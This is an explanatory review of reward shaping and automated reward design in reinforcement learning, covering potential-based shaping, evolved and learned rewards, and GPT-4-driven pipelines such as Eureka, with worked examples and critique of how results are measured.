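# Automatically generated and refined rewards compared with hand-designed dense rewards in reinforcement learning

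## Shaped rewards and how to measure whether they speed up learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and getting numerical feedback. The agent acts on an environment, such as a simulated robot or a video game. At each step, it observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and a reward function returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

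Specialists have usually designed reward functions by hand. They write a formula, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and change the formula. Researchers now also automate this loop, often with a language model that writes the reward as program code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such pipeline and reported that its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This figure compares how well the agents eventually performed, not how much experience they needed to get there.

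### One task and its possible rewards

An agent in a small grid of rooms might have to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a goal square behind the door. The obvious reward is sparse: 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. It matches the task exactly, but an untrained agent learns nothing from it until it happens to complete every step in the right order. The agent scores 0 whether it stands in a corner or gets as far as the open door.

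A dense reward gives the agent feedback on its progress at most steps. For example, the agent might get a small reward for each move towards a key and a larger one for picking it up. Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards like these to speed up learning. But an agent can collect these rewards for their own sake. If it is rewarded every time it picks up the key, it can collect more reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. So the designer needs a success metric that is separate from the reward, such as the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal.

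*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) frames the choice of a reward as a search problem. The problem is defined by a learning agent, a set of environments, a space of candidate reward functions and a success metric, called a fitness function. The optimal reward is the candidate that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness. It need not resemble the fitness function.

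One experiment placed an agent in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained one unit of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experiment tested 3,240 rewards, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for being fed. The gap of 0.04 acts as a small reward for drinking. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one had such a gap, but those that rewarded drinking too much lowered fitness again.

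Singh and colleagues scored the agent's whole history, including its clumsy early steps, so a reward scored higher if the agent learned quickly from it. Ma and colleagues use a variant that scores only the trained policy. They look for the reward R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R and F is the success metric. Under this variant, a reward that takes ten times as long to produce the same policy scores the same, as long as training stays within its budget.

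### Potential-based shaping

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, shows how shaping can go wrong. The agent starts in cell 0, and the goal is in cell 4. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.99, so walking straight to the goal is worth 0.99³, or about 0.97.

Adding a naive bonus for approaching the goal, 0.1 for each step towards it and nothing for a step away, raises the return of the direct walk to 1.36. But an agent that steps towards the goal, steps back and repeats this forever gets 0.1 on every second step, for a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5.03, so the best policy now never reaches the goal.

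Real experiments have produced the same fault. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point (1998, quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which added rewards avoid this. Give each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent the discounted change in potential as it moves from s to s′:

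F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let the potential be 0.1 times the cell number, except at the goal, where it is 0. Stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Stepping back gives 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099 because it comes one step later, so the loop's total shaping reward is zero.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With naive bonus | With potential-based shaping |
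|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.97 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| Pace between cells 0 and 1 forever | 0 | 5.03 | 0 |

The same cancellation occurs along any path, not only in the corridor. Each state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, and the two amounts are equal after discounting. The discounted shaping rewards therefore add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the state after T steps. This sum is −Φ(s₀) if the path ends at potential zero or continues until γᵀ vanishes. The shaping then changes the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved conversely that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

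The potential must be zero in every state where an episode ends, a condition that is easy to miss in code. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), this includes the state in which a time limit cuts the episode off. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one, so any potential it added would stay in the total reward.

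If the totals stay the same, shaping can only help by changing when the agent receives reward. The agent in cell 0 gets 0.099 for its first step to the right, long before it has seen the goal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers algorithms that store Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward after each action in each state. It shows that an agent using such an algorithm with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values already contain the potential, which serves as a first guess about which states are good.

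The best possible guess is V*, the total reward that an optimal policy would earn from each state. With Φ = V*, the best action in any state gets a shaped reward of zero and every worse action gets less, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Designers don't know V* in advance, so they approximate it. Klassen describes an example from the 1999 paper in which an agent receives −1 per step and has to collect flags in a fixed order. The potential is minus the estimated number of steps remaining, based on how many flags the agent has collected. The same method works for the key and the door. If the whole task takes about 30 steps and has three stages, the potential might be −25 at the start, −15 with the key in hand and −5 with the door open. Picking up the key then adds 10 to the reward, and dropping it subtracts 10.

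Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function, V*, as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial Q-values. When every Q-value started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at zero, it improved quickly but took much longer to settle, and a small offset from zero fixed this. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can tell which is best. If they start too low, it sticks with whichever mediocre action it tried early.

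### Why shaping can reduce the samples needed

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) derived a bound on how many samples shaping can save. Without prior knowledge, even the best exploration method must visit every state at least once in the worst case. Shaping saves samples if it lets the agent avoid exploring part of the environment.

The UCBVI algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus for rarely tried ones. A modified version also receives a rough guess Ṽ(s) of V*(s), the best total reward obtainable from each state. It uses the guess to scale the bonus, so it explores unpromising states less, and it caps its value estimates at βṼ(s). The analysis assumes that V*(s) never exceeds βṼ(s), so β, which is at least 1, sets how far the guess may fall short.

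Suppose the right-hand branch at a junction is worth 0.9, the guess for the left-hand branch is 0.3, and β is 2. The left branch is then worth at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so after enough visits the algorithm stops taking it and no longer visits states it could reach only that way. If β is 4, the cap is 1.2, which is above 0.9, so the algorithm can't rule out the left branch from the guess alone.

Their theorem bounds the regret, which is the reward lost over the whole of training compared with the best policy. The leading term grows with the square root of the number of states left after this pruning, rather than of the total number of states. If a guess eliminates 300 of 400 states, that factor halves. In simulated mazes, shaping helped a lot when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor, because it could ignore the half without the goal. Shaping helped much less in a single corridor,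 where there was little to ignore. Modest errors in the guess had little effect, but large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

The theorem explains well how shaping can save samples, but it is weak evidence that any particular reward will do so. It covers a modified algorithm for environments small enough to list state by state, and that algorithm uses Ṽ to steer exploration, whereas a practitioner would simply add a term to the reward. The assumption about β is also demanding. Gupta and colleagues show that an algorithm can estimate β while it learns, but Ṽ must still contain real information about V*. In their simulations they obtained Ṽ by distorting the true V*, which someone writing a reward for a robot hand doesn't have. They also say that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly write heuristic rewards that may well change the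 best policy.

### How people design rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 reinforcement learning practitioners how they had arrived at their most recent reward function, and 92% said they had used trial and error. They then went back to the food-and-water environment to study how this process affects the rewards.

First they trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards under different settings and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed over the whole of training. The rankings hardly agreed, which suggests that how well a reward works depends on the settings. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. One reward kept agents fed for 5,000 to 20,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000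 to 102,000 steps with 0.8.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards written by people, the rankings under PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm) and a closely related method had a correlation of 0.25. For every other pair of algorithms, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few rewards, and the result for settings is firmer. Still, Booth and colleagues have good grounds for saying that designers overfit rewards, meaning a reward that looks good may suit only the algorithm and settings its designer tested it on.

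They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for the task in an hour. The agents could have learned from the sparse reward alone, yet 97% of participants shaped theirs. Only 47% produced a reward whose best policy still solved the task when food and water were far apart. Most had ranked the states by how good they seemed without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant's reward made it optimal to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, the same fault as in the corridor loop. A related fault occurs when the intermediate rewards together far outweigh the reward for finishing.

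These results come from a single toy domain, so the percentages may not carry over to robotics, but the warning about comparisons does. A benchmark's hand-designed reward has usually been tuned alongside a particular algorithm. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on every reward with PPO settings that the benchmark's makers had tuned for the human-written ones. This favours the human-written rewards, but the automated search also selected its rewards under those settings, so we don't know whether either kind would work as well under others.

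### Measures of comparison

The simplest way to compare rewards is by final performance, measured on the success metric after training on each reward for the same number of environment interactions. Sample efficiency is measured by the number of interactions needed to reach a threshold, such as 70% success. The threshold has to be a level of the success metric because different reward functions have different scales. The total number of interactions also includes all those used to train with candidate rewards before the final run.

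Suppose an agent trained with a hand-designed reward reaches 70% success after 20 million interactions and stays there. An agent trained with a generated reward takes 40 million interactions to reach 70%, but reaches 90% by the end of training at 100 million. The search that found the generated reward trained an agent on each of 50 candidate rewards for the full 100 million interactions.

| Measure | Hand-designed reward | Generated reward |
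|---|---|---|
| Success after 100 million interactions | 70% | 90% |
| Interactions to reach 70% | 20 million | 40 million |
| The same, with search cost | 20 million, plus the designer's own trials | 5,040 million |

The generated reward is better on the first line and worse on the second. Moving the threshold to 80% would reverse the result on the second line, because the hand-designed reward never reaches 80%. Comparing rewards at a single threshold can therefore mislead, and comparing whole learning curves is safer. Singh and colleagues and Booth and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by summing the success metric over all of training, though the sum mixes learning speed with final performance.

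Papers often claim faster learning on the basis of final performance. But final scores don't show which reward produced faster learning if training ran long enough for both learning curves to flatten. They are more informative when the training budget is tight, because the faster-learning policy is then usually ahead when training stops. Eureka's main comparison is of final performance, so it doesn't measure learning speed. For each final reward, Ma and colleagues ran PPO five times, took the best of ten checkpoints from each run and averaged the results.

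The resources used to find a reward are harder to compare fairly. A person who works by trial and error also trains agents on rewards that they later discard, and you can't tell from the finished reward how many there were. The runs in an automated search can at least be counted, and the search can save more resources than it uses if people reuse the reward in enough later training runs.

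## Evolved and learned rewards without language models

Researchers used programs to search for rewards long before language models could write code. Early searches trained a new agent on every candidate reward, which is simple but takes a lot of computation. Later methods adjust or learn the reward while an agent trains.

### Evolving a reward from scratch

Genetic programming searches for good programs by scoring a population of small programs, then altering and recombining the best to build the next generation. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied this method to rewards. Each program computed an agent's reward from a few variables describing the state, and its score was the fitness that agents using it achieved over their lifetimes. The search used PushGP, a system whose programs can express any computable function, so nobody had to fix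 the form of the reward in advance.

The test used Singh and colleagues' grid, where food and water lay in two randomly chosen corners, so a good reward had to work across different layouts. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat both the plain fitness-based reward and the best reward from the earlier exhaustive search. That search had tried only a fixed set of values, while evolution could also produce values between them.

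Adding the agent's position as an input improved the evolved reward slightly further, although this search lagged behind the simpler one until about the tenth generation. Niekum also added two or four variables that held only random integers, which slowed progress relatively little. Evolution could therefore pick out the relevant variables, at least from a short list.

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, wrote that such a search might be particularly useful when the agent may face any of several environments, the environment may change over time, or the agent may have a short lifetime. W. Langdon's notes on the article, in a bibliography of genetic programming, describe the improvement as slight in an unchanging environment and larger in changing environments and short lifetimes. This makes sense because a reward that speeds up learning matters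 most when the agent has little time to learn. But the fitness score leaves out the resources used by the search, and Niekum's two-page paper doesn't report how many lifetimes the search used.

### Evolving the weights of a template

Agents learn quickly in a six-by-six grid. A robot policy can take hours to train, so a search over all possible programs would be very slow. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, narrowed the search by writing the terms of the reward themselves and leaving only the numbers to the program. Their method, AutoRL, trained a simulated wheeled robot that senses obstacles with lidar, a laser distance sensor. For driving to a goal, the template was a weighted sum of six terms:

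- a constant for every step
- the negative distance to the goal
- a signal for a collision
- the negative turning speed
- the distance to the nearest obstacle
- a signal for reaching the goal

The success metric was whether the robot reached the goal. AutoRL picked the first 100 sets of weights at random and trained 100 agents in parallel. It scored each finished policy on the success metric and used the scores so far to choose the next weights. A search ran 1,000 trials of 5 million environment steps each, for a total of 5 billion. AutoRL then kept the best reward and searched in the same way for the layer sizes of the agent's neural networks. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days, and Chiang and colleagues say the method is not sample efficient.

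The search found weights that look odd. When driving to a goal, the robot received a reward of about 16 for arriving and a penalty of only 0.12 for a collision. When it followed a path marked by waypoints, the collision penalty was about 34. A designer would be unlikely to choose such different penalties for the same robot, but they come from the search's best trial, which doesn't show that the tasks required them.

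The robots trained in one small building. Chiang and colleagues then tested them in three unfamiliar buildings, 7 to 30 times larger.

| Task and measure | Without AutoRL | With AutoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to a goal: success metric in training | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Driving to a goal: success in new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |
| Following a path: success metric in training | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Following a path: success in new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |

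The hand-tuned agent came much closer in the new buildings than in training, especially at driving to a goal. Its main weakness was twirling, alternating between forward and reverse, which made its paths longer. The lidar covered only 220 degrees, so the robot couldn't detect obstacles behind it when it reversed.

The improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone, because AutoRL also tuned the networks. For path following, it also tuned the spacing of the waypoints and the distance within which a waypoint counted as reached. Chiang and colleagues report that the agents learned this task well only after these two parameters were added to the search. But the distance threshold is also part of the success metric, the share of waypoints reached, so the training scores of 0.26 and 0.56 may not be directly comparable. The success rates in new buildings are better evidence.

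*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) better isolated the effect of the reward. It applied AutoRL to four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: making a four-legged Ant, a two-legged Walker and a Humanoid travel, and getting a Humanoid to stand up. These tasks come with hand-designed rewards. The Humanoid's, for example, combines speed and time spent alive with penalties for effort and impact. AutoRL kept the terms and changed their weights, training up to 1,000 agents per search. One set of searches used distance travelled as the success metric, or height for the standing task. Another used the total standard reward.

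One of the two baselines trained on the standard reward with the learning algorithm's default settings. For the other, the same search software tuned settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor. AutoRL itself always used the default settings. With soft actor-critic (SAC), another common learning algorithm, it beat both baselines on all four tasks. With PPO, it beat the default baseline on all four but the tuned baseline only on Walker and Humanoid. The largest gain was on Humanoid with SAC, where the evolved reward improved on the tuned baseline by 489%, to nearly six times the distance.

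The tuned baseline is more informative than the default one because a search returns the best of up to 1,000 policies, so it benefits from lucky training runs as well as good rewards. An agent trained with default settings does not have this advantage. The comparison with the tuned baseline suggests that a designer with spare computing time may gain more from adjusting the reward than from adjusting the learning algorithm.

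Faust and colleagues' results don't show that evolved rewards make agents learn faster. In some cases, agents with evolved rewards improved more slowly than the baseline agents and peaked only very late in training. The researchers suspect that the baseline agents had got stuck with mediocre policies while the agents with evolved rewards kept improving.

The choice of success metric also affected how the agents behaved. When the search for the standing task maximized the standard reward, the resulting Humanoid jumped and fell over in a loop. When it maximized height, the Humanoid rose steadily to just above kneeling. Neither really stood up, so people still had to work out how to specify what they wanted, even with the weights automated.

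### Weighting a shaping term during training

AutoRL throws away nearly every agent it trains. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, instead adjust the reward while a single agent learns. They start with a shaping reward f that somebody has already written, and learn how much of it to use in each situation. The agent trains on

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

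where r is the task reward and z is an adjustable weight for action a in state s. This sets up two nested problems:

- **Lower level:** change the policy to maximize the expected total of r + z·f.
- **Upper level:** change the weights z so that the resulting policy maximizes the expected total of r alone.

The upper-level objective excludes shaping rewards. If an agent paces back and forth to collect a bonus, as in the corridor example, it earns no task reward, so reducing the weight on that bonus can increase the upper-level objective. Unlike potential-based shaping, this method lets f take any form.

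The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning. The upper level is harder because a weight affects the task reward only through what the policy learns. Hu and colleagues approximate this effect in three ways. The simplest makes the weights an input to the policy, so the algorithm can calculate directly how the policy responds to them. The second uses a single policy update. Because the update depends on z·f, the algorithm can calculate how a slightly larger weight would have changed the new policy. It then runs the new policy on the original task and raises the weight if that change would have increased the task reward. The third and most elaborate method also tracks the influence of earlier weights, but its computing time can grow with the cube of the number of policy parameters.

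This takes much less computation than training 1,000 agents, but each round still requires two runs of the policy, one with the shaped reward to update the policy and one on the original task to update the weights.

The main tests used cartpole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The agent received −1 if the pole fell and otherwise nothing. A helpful shaping reward added 0.1 whenever the agent pushed in the direction that straightened the pole. In the version with discrete actions, PPO alone levelled off at about 170 steps, and every shaping method brought it close to 200. Even adding the shaping reward without learned weights achieved this, so the weights weren't necessary when the shaping was good.

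Hu and colleagues then made the shaping harmful by subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever the pole's angle became smaller. Agents that added this shaping reward directly performed poorly throughout training, as did agents using a method that converts any reward into potential-based form. With continuous actions, the two methods that analyse policy updates recovered to about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping, while the method that feeds the weights to the policy reached only 130. With discrete actions, the two better methods overtook PPO without shaping. Their weights had become negative, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a reward. New agents that started with these weights learned faster than PPO without shaping and performed better by the end of training.

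Shaping rewards that are harmful in every state are easy to correct, though, because reversing their sign makes them helpful. Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing the weight function with a single number. The agent then learned better and faster than with their own methods, whether the shaping was helpful or harmful. Their methods did better when the shaping was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for a pole leaning left, so that no single weight could suit both cases.

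They also tried random shaping rewards between −1 and 1. Their methods again did better than the other shaping methods, but with discrete actions they reached only 150 steps, fewer than the 170 PPO reached without shaping. The algorithm can therefore reduce the damage from useless shaping, but not entirely remove it.

A further experiment on five MuJoCo tasks kept the standard rewards as the task reward and added a shaping term that favoured weak motor forces. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained with the two better methods first reduced their effort and then increased it again, and they far outperformed agents trained with the other shaping methods. The hand-designed dense reward still defined success, so this experiment only tested how well the methods withstood a bad shaping term.

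*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) criticizes the approach for needing a useful shaping reward in advance, and uses a second agent to construct one from scratch. The cartpole results suggest that the requirement is slightly weaker, since the shaping reward must contain information but can have the wrong sign. The two-level formulation is still used, for instance in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the extra layer of optimization is a drawback.

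### Learning a reward from stages

Many tasks have natural stages, and it is often easier to recognize that a robot has completed one than to score its progress towards it. *DrS* ("dense reward learning from stages"; Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) uses this to learn a dense reward. A person supplies stage indicators, which are yes-or-no tests of whether the robot has reached a given stage, and the program learns to score progress between stages.

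DrS divides a task into stages using success indicators. For opening a cabinet door, there are three: the robot has grasped the handle, the door is open far enough, and the door is still. The robot is in stage 0 before the grasp, and it completes the task when it satisfies all three indicators. DrS labels each attempt with the highest stage it reached. It then trains a separate classifier for each stage k, using attempts that got beyond stage k as positive examples and all others as negative examples. If the robot grasps the handle but never opens the door, the attempt is a positive example for stage 0 and a negative example for stage 1. The classifiers give higher scores to states that tend to occur in attempts that got further.

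The reward for arriving in a state s′ at stage k is

R(s′) = k + α · tanh(Dₖ(s′))

where Dₖ is the output of that stage's classifier. The tanh function squeezes the output into the range from −1 to 1, and α is 1/3. Rewards in stage 1 therefore lie between 0.67 and 1.33, and those in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. Even the worst state in a later stage earns more than the best state in an earlier one. This holds for any α below 1/2.

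Earlier methods trained a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from the agent's own attempts, and used its score as the reward. As the agent improves, the two become nearly identical and the classifier gives both the same score, so the finished reward is useless for training another agent. DrS instead trains the classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones and keeps old attempts, so the two groups stay different.

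Mu and colleagues used ManiSkill, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, to test whether the rewards could be reused. They learned a reward on one set of objects, froze it and used it to train new agents on different objects, over 1,000 in all.

| Task family | Objects used to learn the reward | New objects | Learned reward compared with hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-Place | 74 | about 1,600 | Comparable |
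| Turn Faucet | 10 | 50 | Comparable |
| Open Cabinet Door | 4 | 6 | Not as good |

The comparison measured both learning speed and final performance, using SAC and five seeds per reward. In all three families, the learned reward beat a reward equal to the stage number k, which produced little success within the training budget. The classifiers clearly add something beyond the list of stages. It is less clear why cabinet doors were harder, but four may be too few to learn from.

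The learning curves start after DrS has learned the reward, which takes a full reinforcement learning run. A designer could reuse the reward from that run for 1,600 objects in Pick-and-Place, but for only six doors in Open Cabinet Door.

Demonstrations are another hidden input. DrS can work without them, but these experiments used 100 to 200 per task family, all from an agent that had already learned the task. If that agent was trained on the benchmark's hand-designed dense reward, some of the knowledge built into that reward reached the learned one through the demonstrations. The learned reward depended more obviously on the hand-designed one in a smaller experiment on HalfCheetah, a running task. It performed about as well as the hand-designed reward, but an attempt counted as successful only if its total hand-designed reward exceeded 4,800.

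The stage indicators still save a lot of human work. ManiSkill's reward for opening cabinet doors has more than 100 lines of code and over 20 adjustable numbers, and the benchmark's makers told Mu and colleagues that they had spent over a month on it. The stage indicators take seven lines, though they rely on a grasp-detection function that the benchmark already provided. They have one adjustable number, which Mu and colleagues left at its default.

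Each task family needed only one new test, which checked whether the robot had grasped the object, whether it had grasped the handle, or whether the faucet had started to move, depending on the family. The other indicators came from the benchmark's definition of success. The exact thresholds also matter little. In Pick-and-Place, the object counted as placed within 2.5 cm of its target, and relaxing this to 5 or 10 cm hardly changed how fast agents learned.

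The number of stages matters more. Agents in Pick-and-Place learned more slowly with two stages instead of three, and with only one stage the learned reward failed to train new agents at all. So the person writing the indicators still has to know the main steps of the task. The indicators are easy to check in a simulator, but a robot training in the real world would need touch sensors or cameras to tell whether it had grasped something.

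### Human input to each method

Genetic programming required the least human input, only a success metric and a list of variables, but it had been shown to work only in a tiny grid. The methods that worked on simulated robots required more. AutoRL required a template whose terms already covered the relevant quantities, such as collisions and distance to the goal. Hu and colleagues' method required a complete shaping term, though it could be a bad one, and DrS required an ordered list of stages. In each case, people decided which features of the task the reward should respond to, and the program worked out the numerical values.

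## Eureka: evolutionary search over reward code

A language model can propose the features of a reward as well as its numerical parameters. If a user asks for a reward for a robot opening a drawer, the model may write code that measures the distance from the hand to the handle without being told that this distance matters. Two pipelines from 2023 relied on this ability to different degrees. Language to Rewards had the model choose and adjust terms that people had written, while Eureka had it write the whole reward function and revise the code after agents had trained on it.

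### Fixed terms in Language to Rewards

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in two steps. In the first, GPT-4 turns an instruction, such as a request to stand upright on two feet, into a description of the motion by filling in a template. The template for a four-legged robot has blanks for the height and tilt of the torso, the direction, the speed and the position of each foot. In the second step, GPT-4 translates the description into calls to prewritten functions, which set the parameters of the reward:

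R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the gap between some quantity and its target, n turns the gap into a penalty, and wᵢ is a weight. If the target height of the torso is 0.65 m and the penalty is the squared gap, a robot whose torso is at 0.3 m loses about 0.12 (0.35²) times the weight. GPT-4 picks the targets and can switch terms off, but it can't add a term. The prompt includes facts such as the robot's height when it stands on two feet, about 0.65 m.

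A planner called MuJoCo MPC uses this reward to choose actions, without any agent learning from it. The planner simulates possible movements, carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. The robot therefore responds in real time, and a user can correct it as it moves. Yu and colleagues needed four instructions to make the simulated robot stand up and moonwalk.

The system solved 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand. A baseline in which the language model combined prewritten movement skills solved 50%. Yu and colleagues did not test hand-designed rewards, so these figures don't show how the generated rewards compare with expert ones. The template clearly helped, because without it GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but left out the reward for the hand approaching the handle.

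Yu and colleagues list two main drawbacks of this design. Somebody has to write a template for each type of robot, and the fixed terms limit what the reward can express, so it can't, for example, change over time. They accepted these limits because fixed terms made the system more stable. Much as in AutoRL, people supplied the terms and the program set the numbers.

### The search loop

Ma and colleagues did away with the template. Eureka works as follows:

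1. A script copies the part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, a task description such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible" and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards independently of each other. Each is a Python function that returns the total reward and the value of every component.
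3. PPO trains one agent on each candidate that runs without errors, and the success metric scores the resulting policies.
4. The program picks the candidate with the highest score and writes a text summary of how its training went. The summary gives the value of each component, the success metric and the episode length at regular intervals during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning candidate with its summary and writes 16 new candidates.

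Each search produces 80 candidates over five iterations. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches, or 400 candidates, and reported the best result.

Writing 16 candidates at once guards against faulty code. If half of all candidates failed to run, all 16 would fail in only about one batch in 65,000. In practice, the first batch for every environment included at least one candidate that ran.

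The success metric can show that an agent failed, and the summary can help show why. If the summary shows that one component stayed constant throughout training, the agent probably learned nothing from it, and GPT-4 can rescale, rewrite or remove it. Niekum's genetic programming altered its programs without such information.

Eureka is a simple form of evolutionary search, because each batch descends from a single parent and GPT-4 never combines two candidates. GPT-4 receives only the best candidate from the latest batch and that candidate's summary, so the next batch builds on that candidate even if the latest batch was worse than the one before. Eureka still returns the best candidate from all iterations.

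All this training is practical because NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator runs on graphics processors and can make training up to a thousand times faster. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors. Eureka trains only one agent per candidate reward to save computation. Ma and colleagues note in the first version of their paper that this makes the scores noisier.

### How GPT-4 edits a reward

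Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a reward for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. In the table, d is how far the object is from the target orientation, x is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and ω is the object's angular speed.

| Component | First version | After three edits |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | e^(−20d) | 0.5 · e^(−30d) |
| Nearest fingertip | x | 0.3 · e^(−10x) |
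| Angular speed above 0.5 | None | −0.2 · e^(−5(ω − 0.5)) |

The first edit makes the orientation reward stricter by raising a number from 20 to 30, so at d = 0.05 the exponential falls from 0.37 to 0.22. The second edit changes the form of a component and corrects a mistake. The first version added the distance x to the reward, so the reward rose when the hand kept its fingers away from the object. In the new version, the reward rises as a finger gets closer.

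The third edit adds a component that GPT-4 named an angular velocity penalty, but the penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. Before weighting, it is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and less than 0.001 at a speed of 2.

The same faulty formula appears in a logged search on the ShadowHand task, where the success metric is the number of target orientations the hand reaches in a row. The first winning reward had only an orientation component and scored 9.29. GPT-4 then added a penalty for angular speeds above 5, and the score rose to 10.43. But at a speed of 5.5 this penalty is already below 0.01, so it barely changes the reward for fast spinning. The 12% rise may be largely luck, because each score came from a single training run and the second reward was the best of its batch.

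The summary was more clearly useful on Humanoid, where a two-legged robot has to run. One reward added the exponential of the robot's speed to the exponential of its torso height. The summary showed that the speed component grew from about 1 to more than 200 during training, while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 responded by dividing the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, so a speed that had contributed 235 to the reward now contributed about 3. It also added a penalty for effort. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

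GPT-4's explanations are therefore a poor guide to why a reward works. The search can still succeed when the explanations are wrong, because it selects candidate rewards by how well the trained agents perform.

### Results on 29 tasks

The tests covered 29 tasks and 10 simulated robots. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, including balancing a pole on a cart, running, and turning objects in a robot hand. The other 20 came from a benchmark in which two robot hands work together, for instance to throw and catch an object or open a bottle. Both benchmarks supply a hand-designed reward and a success metric for every task.

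Besides the win rate of 83%, Ma and colleagues report an average normalized improvement of 52%. Both figures need some unpacking.

In the more detailed results, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par to human level" on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The 83% therefore appears to include ties, and Eureka may have been strictly better on a smaller share of tasks. The hand-designed reward did better on the other five tasks.

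The 52% is based on a score that puts different tasks on the same scale:

score = (generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

The score compares the values of the success metric after training on the generated reward, on the hand-designed reward, and on the success metric itself, which serves as the sparse reward. If agents reach 8 with the generated reward, 6 with the hand-designed one and 2 with the sparse one, the score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 1.5. A score of 1 means that the generated reward matches the hand-designed one.

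The score becomes very large if the hand-designed reward is hardly better than the sparse one. One generated reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited every task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Even with this limit, tasks with the maximum score weigh heavily in the average. If eight tasks scored 3 and the other 21 exactly matched the hand-designed reward, the average improvement would be 55%. The reported average of 52% could therefore come from large gains on a few tasks and none on most, and it doesn't mean that agents succeeded 52% more often.

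Some evidence suggests that Eureka's results don't depend on Isaac Gym. In a MuJoCo version of the Humanoid task, where the code describes the observations very differently, training with Eureka's reward produced a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the standard reward.

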